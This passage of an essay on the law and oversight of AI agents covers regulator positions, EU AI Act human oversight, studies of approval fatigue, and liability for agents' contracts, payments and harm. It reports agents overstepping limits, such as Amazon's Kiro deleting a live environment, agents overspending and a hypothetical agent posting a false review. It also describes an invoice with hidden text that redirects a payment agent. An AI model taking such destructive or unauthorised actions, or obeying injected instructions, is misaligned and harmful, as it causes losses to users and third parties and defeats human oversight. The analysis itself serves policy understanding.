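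The rule is useful because a company can apply it before anything goes wrong, without predicting what the agent will decide. But the AEPD presents it only as a minimum, and it does not replace Article 22. For example, another agent might read only the shop's own verified sales records and pause accounts with many refunds. That agent would satisfy the Rule of 2 because no stranger can feed it instructions, but it would still make automated decisions about people.

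An agent that emails a customer's file to the wrong person may not have made a decision in the sense of Article 22, but it has still disclosed personal data. The AEPD treats such actions as risks that the controller must manage separately. It also warns against blaming the employee who supervised the agent for failures that began with the design, since the controller chose the agent and decided what it could do.

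### What the UK regulator is asking

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that it had enquired about recent tests and deployments of agents. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. The reported cases include the Hugging Face incident. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

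Such incidents raise fewer questions of scope under data protection law than under the AI Act, where it is disputed whether the rules cover a model that is still being tested. If a company's test involves processing personal data, data protection law can apply even if the model is never put on the market.

The ICO is also raising with the government some problems in how developers train models. It considers that current training practices make it difficult to comply with data protection law, and that regulators cannot solve this alone. Because these problems concern training, raising them does little to help a shop that uses a refund agent. The government has separately asked for evidence on how AI challenges the existing rules, in *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*.

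The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents on the same day as its announcement. It ran until 20 November and covered six themes, including automated decisions, transparency and purpose limitation. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page document explains how the ICO interprets current law but creates no binding rules.

The ICO has made thirty requests for evidence, five of them on automated decisions, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). In one, it asks how logs can help organisations make lawful decisions in several stages, as in the photographer's case. In others, it asks for tamper-evident records of which agent did what, and for real examples of how organisations judged whether a new purpose was compatible with the old one. The ICO concedes that "policy alone can't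 address many of the challenges".

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising published on 13 November 2026, takes the same position on responsibility. It finds that agents create no new data protection requirements in that field, and that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by handing a campaign to an agent. These findings establish who has to comply, at least in the regulator's view, but not how a company can show that it understood and supervised forty steps.

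The evidence will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO (2026) also promised separate guidance on agents in its plans for 2026/27. The code first needs secondary legislation, and Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* described its timing as unclear. Many shops will probably be using refund agents before the code arrives.

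## Human oversight when the agent acts first

Under data protection law, a person can sometimes demand that a human review one particular decision. The EU AI Act requires something broader for high-risk systems, namely that people can oversee the whole system while it runs. Oversight can mean three different activities, and the printer errand has room for each:

- Approving: the agent asks before it pays, and nothing happens until the manager agrees.
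- Watching: the agent works by itself while the manager follows along and can stop it.
- Checking afterwards: the manager reads the receipt and the log once the printer is on its way.

With a recommender system, there was little reason to separate approving, watching and checking afterwards, because someone who read the ranking before choosing did all three at once. When an agent acts, only approval is certain to come before any harm. Watching helps if a manager notices the problem in time, and checking afterwards helps if the company can still reverse the action.

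People can also do some of the oversight before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits on their coding agents in advance and plan tasks with them, as well as watching them and reviewing the results.

### The text of Articles 14 and 26(2)

Article 14 binds providers. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

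- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other paragraphs require deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

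Neither article requires a person to approve each action, except when a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data. The deployer of such a system may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it, though some police and border uses can be exempt. Lawmakers evidently could have required advance approval for other systems too, but did not.

Both articles will apply to the agent that screens job applicants but not to the one that buys printers, which is not high-risk. Their assumptions are still worth testing on ordinary tasks, because company policies and new bills tend to use the same terms.

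### A payment, a database and a booking

Article 14 presupposes that people can understand what the system is doing, that they have time to step in, that halting is safe and that they can undo the effects. Three agent actions put these assumptions under strain:

| | Sent payment | Deleted database | Half-finished booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the overseer understand it? | The amount and the payee, yes; whether the invoice is genuine, perhaps not | The command may be short and reveal little about what it destroys | Each step, yes; the whole plan, only with some effort |
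| Is there time to step in? | Seconds, unless someone holds the payment | Often none once the command runs | Yes, between the steps |
| Is halting safe? | Yes before the payment, useless after it | Perhaps not, since half a database may be no better than none | No, if the agent has paid for a flight and has no hotel yet |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only if the recipient or the bank cooperates | Only from a backup, without the latest entries | Depends on the cancellation terms |

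The payment example fails mainly on the last row, because a manager can understand the payment perfectly and still be unable to get the money back. In the database example, one command can delete years of a company's data in seconds, leaving the overseer little time to intervene. In the booking example, the overseer has plenty of time to press the stop button, but pressing it does the damage. If the agent has bought a non-refundable flight and is about to reserve the last hotel room in town, the overseer should probably let it finish.

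Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an action is reversible depends on the action itself and how hard it is to undo, regardless of who authorised it. They contrast an agent that creates a pending record, which a caseworker can still amend, with one that submits the final version. A company can often choose the first kind, for example by having the agent schedule payments for the next morning, move deleted data to a folder that empties after thirty days, or hold both a flight and a room before paying for either. This makes the agent slower, but it leaves time for someone to press a stop button before the action is final.

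The word "output" in Article 14 causes a smaller problem. If a screening agent has rejected an applicant by email, the recruiter needs only a minute to reverse the decision in the company's records, but the applicant may already have taken another job.

### The criticism of Article 14, and a reply

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Article naively assumes that people can follow an agent in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Agents can work faster than people and hand parts of the task to other agents. An emergency shutdown needs a predefined trigger, which is hard to specify for an agent that keeps meeting new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. In a shorter article, Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, whereas controlling agents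 requires technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and it lets the provider build them into the system. On this reading, nobody has to watch a screening agent read CVs. The provider could design the agent to hold every rejection for a day, cap the number of rejections and log its reasons, and could have a separate program flag odd patterns for the recruiter.

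Nannini and colleagues are broadly confident in the existing framework, but they argue that any technical standard for Article 14 will have to address the oversight gap that arises when a system carries out many steps by itself. A draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still confidential when they wrote in April 2026, and the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year.

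The reply is right about the wording, but "commensurate" also means that a provider must strengthen oversight when it gives its agent more autonomy. Article 14(1) still requires oversight by natural persons, so while caps, logs and automatic checks can reduce what a person has to review, someone must review the rest.

Gardhouse and colleagues also object that providers must specify oversight measures while deployers, who are closest to the agent, need not implement them. That seems too strong. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which assumes that they will implement those measures. Deployers do keep a lot of freedom in how they do this, and a provider can write instructions with little detail. Gardhouse and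 colleagues find that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough for hands-on oversight, so the provider may also know too little about the underlying model.

Practitioners on a forum run by the European Commission have debated how human oversight of agents might work in practice. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post, argues that the system should record whether each consequential action was permitted, denied or sent to a person, and why. Its example is an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each step looks harmless, but in sequence they amount to stealing the data and deleting the originals. A commenter, Remy Wehrung, replied that the first question should be why anyone gave one agent all three permissions, and that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post and promotes a tool of this kind,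 answered that banks do score every transaction and pass a small fraction to people.

Wehrung and Sirkkavaara are expressing personal opinions, but their positions are closer than they sound. Wehrung wants agents to have fewer dangerous permissions, Sirkkavaara wants fewer actions to reach a human reviewer, and neither expects a person to approve every action.

### How people answer an agent's requests

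The best field data on approval come from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before it acted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which is more revealing. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, but they must have read some of it to do so.

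Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching the agent work, and that rules requiring approval of every action would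 create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The shift seems real, but it is weaker evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also sells the agent, which is more useful when people have to approve less. Nearly all of these users were writing software, where a test often shows quickly whether the work is good, but a manager who lets an agent answer customers has no such test.

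Developers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent is hardly faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another admitted to reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. Survey respondents probably overstate their diligence. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so many of them already sort requests by risk.

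Approval requests sometimes give even a careful user too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports falling into both groups. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to problems.

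### Experiments on catching mistakes

Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped the command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

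The 13.6% figure may deserve less weight because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check. Developers guarding their own company's data would presumably do better. Low stakes explain the decline over a session less easily, since they applied equally to early and late requests. Approval fatigue would be expected to produce such a decline.

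People did much better in an experiment with fewer requests and plainer language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

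Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less, even though people write advance rules calmly and only once. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that the agent asked them about. They felt no less in control than the others.

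Yan's results call for caution because Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment, and some participants may just have liked the idea of a lounge. But the experiment is evidence against a policy that lets each employee choose the limits. Limits set in advance save attention only if they settle decisions, and most participants preferred to leave those decisions open.

Checking afterwards is difficult for a different reason, because a finished result looks convincing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes code that visibly failed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, even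 though many had done some checks. Agents can make silent errors in other tasks too, such as buying an overpriced printer or rejecting a good applicant.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a better display of the agent's work was a less effective remedy than they had hoped. They studied an agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps. In the first of three studies, each with 12 participants, people working with the agent miscalculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though the cart held only two.

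The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a provider that cites its dashboard as proof of effective oversight should have to show that people catch more mistakes with it.

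Supervision helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. But the agent's written plan and live actions appeared side by side, which divided their attention. Participants were happy to delegate routine steps but wanted to make the important decisions themselves, especially financial ones that are hard to reverse.

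### The arithmetic of review

The number of requests affects how long human review takes and how careful it can be. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each. Reviewing them all would take about 2.2 hours. If a program ranks the actions and passes on only the riskiest 5%, the reviewer can check those 20 in under seven minutes. The company could also use some of the saved time to give each action two minutes. The 20 reviews would then take 40 minutes, and the reviewer could open an invoice before approving the payment.

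Suppose five of the day's actions are harmful, and a very good reviewer catches each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of catching all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the reviewer misses at least one on about 41% of such days. To reduce that to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99% of harmful actions, and no group of people in these experiments came close to that rate.

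The ranking can also make mistakes. If the program sends the reviewer only four in five of the harmful actions, the chance of catching any given one falls from 0.9 to 0.72, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before. At least one is then missed on 81% of days.

A reviewer's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since someone who is tired or in a hurry tends to miss several things in a row. In an extreme case, a reviewer catches all five bad actions on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth. The average is still half a missed action a day, but something slips through on only 10% of days, compared with 41% if mistakes are independent. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm. It may be if the five actions are separate bad purchases. If they are five steps of one theft, catching a single step might be enough to stop it. A reviewer whose mistakes are independent would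 miss all five steps on only one day in 100,000, while the reviewer with bad days would miss them all on one day in ten.

### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

A rule that requires a human in the loop guarantees only that a person is present. A reviewer who has half an hour to answer 400 requests, or four and a half seconds for each, satisfies it. Workplace clauses that tell staff to check all output have the same weakness. A company can comply fully with either while its reviewers catch few harmful actions and sign off on the rest.

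Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". This could prevent inadequate oversight if authorities take the support requirement seriously. A reviewer with four and a half seconds per request hardly has "the necessary support", however competent they are. Nor does a junior recruiter have "authority" if nobody expects them to overrule the screening agent. But the article sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of requests, and a deployer that wants to save money will interpret it loosely.

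A more useful rule would base oversight on the type of action. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent decides for itself when to ask. Escalation takes less of the reviewer's attention, but it fails if the agent is confidently wrong. A company might therefore require a checkpoint for every permanent deletion and every payment above a certain sum, use escalation for doubtful cases, and let the agent do the rest within fixed limits. The reviewer would then get few requests, most of which deserve a careful look.

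Whoever enforces the rule also has to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly studies of whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and a trained person next to it, but a checklist would not have shown Anthropic that its testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

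A deployer could copy Anthropic's method instead. For example, an employer could add a few obviously qualified applicants to the screening agent's list of rejections every month and count how many the recruiter reinstates. This would take an afternoon and would measure whether the recruiter's review makes a difference, though it would be far from a full study, and recruiters might start watching for the planted cases.

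### Amazon's Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access to one of its services. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the person using it, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required.

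Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer asked about it. If so, Gardhouse and Oueslati make the event sound larger than it was by describing it as a regional AWS outage. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

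The two accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment using any other tool, but that person would have had to think of deleting it. With an agent, excessive permissions become dangerous even if nobody at the company would have thought of using them that way.

Neither account makes clear whether an engineer approved the deletion or had switched off the approval requests. Either way, an engineer was in charge of the tool, so a rule requiring a human in the loop might well have been satisfied. Article 14 would not have helped, because a coding agent of this kind is not normally a high-risk system.

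Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, but a company also has good reason to add a second reviewer after a human mistake. A colleague who is asked about a few such changes a week is also much better placed to judge them than a developer who clicks through hundreds of requests a day. Narrower permissions would have been more dependable, because they would have stopped the deletion even if both people had approved it.

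## Who answers for an agent's contracts, payments and harm

The Kiro outage was largely Amazon's own problem, because the agent, the deleted environment and the engineers were all Amazon's. When an agent costs an outsider money, who pays depends on contract law, payment law, consumer protection law and tort law (the law on compensating people for harm). Most of these rules predate chatbots.

Contract and tort law are older than AI rules, which may be an advantage. They deal with what somebody did, while rules for recommender systems and chatbots deal with what a system shows to a person and so achieve little once nobody is looking. A company that sells drinks through a vending machine is the seller of each drink, and it can't keep a customer's coin on the ground that no employee was present. The tool used seldom changes whose act it was. The law firm Baker McKenzie similarly says that in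 the United States, agents bring AI under laws on conduct because they act, and that responsibility generally falls on the people and companies behind them.

On this view, a company that gives an agent a mailbox and a payment card is only doing business in a new way, and it remains responsible for the results. This is the best argument against writing new liability law for agents, and it is strongest for contracts.

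### Electronic agents in contract law

The E-SIGN Act of 2000, the US federal law on electronic signatures, covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated tool that can start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual at the time". A contract does not lose its legal effect solely because such an agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

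Congress probably had simpler programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock when it runs low. But the definition assumes that nobody is watching the program, so it fits the office agent better than most AI rules do. Baker McKenzie notes that the definition leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable to someone.

Suppose US law governs the printer errand, and the agent was told to stay under 300 euros. If it buys the overpriced printer for 289, it has followed its instructions, and the purchase binds the company. If it buys one for 340, the company will say it never agreed to that price. The shop will reply that the order was placed with the company's account, password and card, and that nobody mentioned a limit. The shop should win, because the company could have capped the card at 300 euros, while the shop had no way to prevent the overspending.

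The result may change if the seller had reason to suspect an error, because US contract law can release a buyer from a mistake that the seller knew or should have known about. If an agent orders 340 printers for an office of six people, the company can argue that this rule applies. Knowledge is harder to establish when software acts on both sides. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer of the trading software had known. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. The developers of a language model do not write out the steps it will take, so a court would learn little about the printer order from what they knew.

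Suppose instead that the agent ticks a box to accept the shop's terms, which include a monthly toner subscription. A person who ticks such a box without reading the terms is normally bound by them if they were reasonably visible. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, also lets electronic agents form a contract with each other even if no individual reviewed the terms. The company is therefore probably bound by the subscription. The rule is easy to apply to agents because it never required anyone to read the terms. But the terms have to be visible so that a buyer has a chance to refuse them, and the manager never had that chance.

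The same reasoning mostly applies when an agent registers an account nobody asked for because a shop shows its prices only to account holders. A company that sends an agent to buy things can expect it to accept ordinary terms. The company has a better case against a term unrelated to the purchase, such as permission to use the company's name in advertising.

### Agency law and its limits

Agency law determines when a human assistant's act legally counts as someone else's. The Restatement, as quoted by Desai and Riedl, defines agency as a consensual relationship in which one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), under the principal's control and with the power to affect the principal's legal relations. An agent has actual authority to do whatever the principal has expressly or impliedly allowed. Apparent authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a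 third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act.

A human buyer with a limit of 300 euros has no actual authority to spend 340. But if the company has given the buyer its account and card, the shop can probably rely on the buyer's apparent authority to hold the company to the purchase. Applying this analogy to software leads to the same sensible result as before.

Desai and Riedl want agency law to apply to AI agents "only by analogy", because software is not a legal person and cannot agree to act for anyone. Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, a test that is hard to apply to software. A court could instead ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood by an instruction such as "replace the broken printer".

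The analogy has a more serious weakness when an agent exceeds its authority. A human who claims authority they don't have is usually liable to the third party for the loss, so the shop can recover from either the principal or the agent. If the agent is software and its principal is not bound, the shop has nobody to recover from. The principal also has less recourse. A company can claim compensation from a human buyer who ignores the limit, but if software ignores it, the company has to claim the 40 euros from the vendor, whose terms may well exclude such claims.

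A court could avoid these problems by treating software purely as an instrument, as the Restatement does. The software would then have no authority to exceed, and the order for 340 euros would be the company's own. This protects the shop, but it is hard on the company if a stranger's hidden text made the agent buy the printer. The rules on fraud would release the company if the shop had planted the text, but they would not help much against an innocent shop that has already delivered.

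Desai and Riedl also warn that treating software as a legal agent might encourage courts to treat it as a legal person, which could shield the people behind it. They would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Much online commerce runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send each other requests, and these can enforce limits on what an agent may do. If the card or the shop's interface rejects any order above 300 euros, nobody has to argue about whether the agent had authority to spend more. Such limits work well for prices but less well for instructions that can't be expressed as numbers. An interface cannot check, for example, whether the manager would have accepted a refurbished printer as a replacement. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain their actions in time for users to prevent or reverse them.

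### What a company's software tells customers

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount. The airline refused to pay it. Before a civil tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives" and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

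The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court. Air Canada's argument was also weak because it would have failed for a human employee too, since companies are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers. The chatbot only gave advice, and the customer bought the ticket himself, so the harm depended on a person acting on that advice, as drafters of the older rules assumed. The case would have been easier if an agent had sold him the ticket at the lower fare, because he would then have had a contract at that price.

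Regulators have since taken the same position as the tribunal. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another firm designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

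In one of the guidance's examples, an agent handles refunds for a shop. The shop should design the agent around customers' statutory rights and its own returns policy, and someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns period, the shop must quickly correct its instructions. If the agent wrongly refuses a private customer's refund, the shop is responsible just as if a clerk had refused. But regular review doesn't require anyone to check a refusal before it goes out, so a customer who believes the agent and gives up may never get the money.

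In the United States, Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes consumer protection liability as extending to the actions of autonomous agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that law. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, dissented in 2024 when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible, since a company can be liable for its own agent without the model's developer being liable for what every customer does. They leave open when a developer should share liability.

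### Harm, and the defence that the AI did it

In California, defendants sued over harm can no longer make Air Canada's argument. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie, the defendant can still bring evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and the fault of others.

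If the office agent posts a false review of the shop to speed up the refund, and the shop sues in California, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose to post the review. It can still say that nothing in the vendor's documentation suggested the agent might do so. This defense gives nearly the same account of events, but as evidence of what the company could foresee, and it may well be true.

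The shop also needs a legal ground for its claim, and AB 316 does not provide one. If a human employee had posted the review while chasing the refund, the company could be liable even if its managers had done nothing wrong, because employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Courts have not settled whether this rule extends to software. If they treat the agent as an instrument, the shop may have to show that the company itself was careless, for example by giving the agent a review account it did not need. A company could then reduce its liability by replacing an employee with an agent, a result legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

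### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including software that runs in the cloud. It replaces rules from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

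A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a security update, within its control. These provisions suit agents well. The main remaining gap is that a developer whose model behaves in a way nobody had seen before might raise the defence that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

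Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes purely financial losses and data used for professional purposes. The directive can apply if a private person's agent deletes the family photographs, but not if the office agent spends 40 euros too much or wipes the company's customer database.

The directive may fit agents better than chatbots. Its preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so a developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice was only information. That argument would be hard to make about an agent that has deleted a folder. National law governs harm outside the directive. The European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI in 2025.

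### Whether an agent's payment counts as authorised

A buyer who is bound by an agent's purchase may still want the bank to return the money. Under payment law, the bank usually bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, so a refund depends on what the buyer authorised by giving the agent a card.

US law treats debit and credit cards differently. A debit card transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. But anyone the customer has given the card or password to counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. Use of a credit card is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

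If a private buyer's agent pays $340 for a printer when its limit was $300, neither rule on unauthorised payments is likely to help, because the buyer supplied the card and received the printer. Returning the printer without accepting it might give a credit card holder grounds for a dispute that a debit card holder lacks.

A bank is poorly placed to judge whether an agent exceeded its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a banking conference in November, points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would be fair for a clear limit of $300, because the provider could have built the limit into the product. The rule would be harder to apply to an instruction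 like "find me something decent", because nobody can say when the agent has exceeded it.

In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the customer has consented in the form agreed with the bank, and one consent can cover a series of payments. For most online payments, the bank must also check the customer's identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. So EU payment law often requires approval for each payment, although its drafters were thinking of card fraud. If the customer confirms the amount shown on the phone, the payment is authorised. The protection is weaker for payments exempt from the check, such as small amounts or payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted. If the customer lets the agent pass the check by itself, the bank may call this gross negligence, in which case the customer bears the whole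 loss.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from a UK security think tank, tests the UK's rules, which grew out of the EU's, on a harder case. A very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The business has two possible routes to its money:

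| Route | Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of an unauthorised payment | The business did not consent to the payment | It consented in advance to the agent paying invoices |
| Reimbursement for payment scams, since October 2024 | A fraudster manipulated, deceived or persuaded "a consumer" into paying (the scheme includes very small businesses) | The fraudster deceived the agent, and the owner never saw the invoice |

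RUSI concludes that the payment does not clearly fit either of the two. The first route looks more promising than that suggests, because a customer who consents to pay a supplier at its known account has not necessarily consented to pay a stranger at a new one. If the customer had let the agent choose recipients freely, the bank would have the better argument. But UK rules do not specify which kind of consent a customer gives when setting up an agent.

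The second route depends on the older rules' premise that harm passes through a person's choice. A court could read the scheme generously, since the fraudster deceived the business by deceiving the software it relied on. A bank could reply that the scheme protects people from pressure and trickery, and that customers who install an agent have chosen a different risk. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had already warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and the risks of a "liability transfer".

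### The position of the UK regulators

On 30 October 2026 the DRCF's four UK regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on personal AI agents, which act for consumers. According to the regulators' summary, it explains how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents, what work each regulator is doing and how they will cooperate as use grows. On 16 November the regulators sent ministers a joint letter on what they expect of firms that launch such agents (DRCF, 2026).

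The first large test came eight days later, when Meta launched Muse in the UK. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to agents as it does to any other product. A supplier must explain the agent's risks and limitations and give customers easy control over what it can access and do. The supplier's terms must be fair and consistent with its marketing, and should not contain "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". After several weeks of talks with the CMA, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer.

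The March guidance covers shops whose agents deal with customers, while this statement covers customers who use their own agents. This difference matters because a buyer's agent can cause a loss without the shop doing anything wrong. The CMA places the duties on suppliers because they will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works. But it also advises customers to check their settings regularly and match them to the risks they are "prepared to accept". A supplier that has explained a setting clearly could use that advice against a customer who chose the wrong one. Fair terms stop Meta from quietly shifting every loss to the customer, but they do not determine who bears the loss when both have behaved reasonably.

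### Four companies and a folder of photographs

Under older law, somebody can nearly always be held responsible, but this may not help the person who was harmed. The law firm Ashurst points to the "many hands" problem that the UK regulators raised in their March paper: accountability is spread over model developers, system providers and deployers, and it gets harder to trace as errors cascade from one system to the next.

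Take a retired teacher whose new printer does not work. With her permission, the shop's support agent connects to her computer to install some missing software. The disk is full, so the agent deletes what it takes to be duplicates, including the only copies of her family photographs. A specialist charges 900 euros to recover most of them. Four companies had a part in this:

| Company | Contribution | Likely defence |
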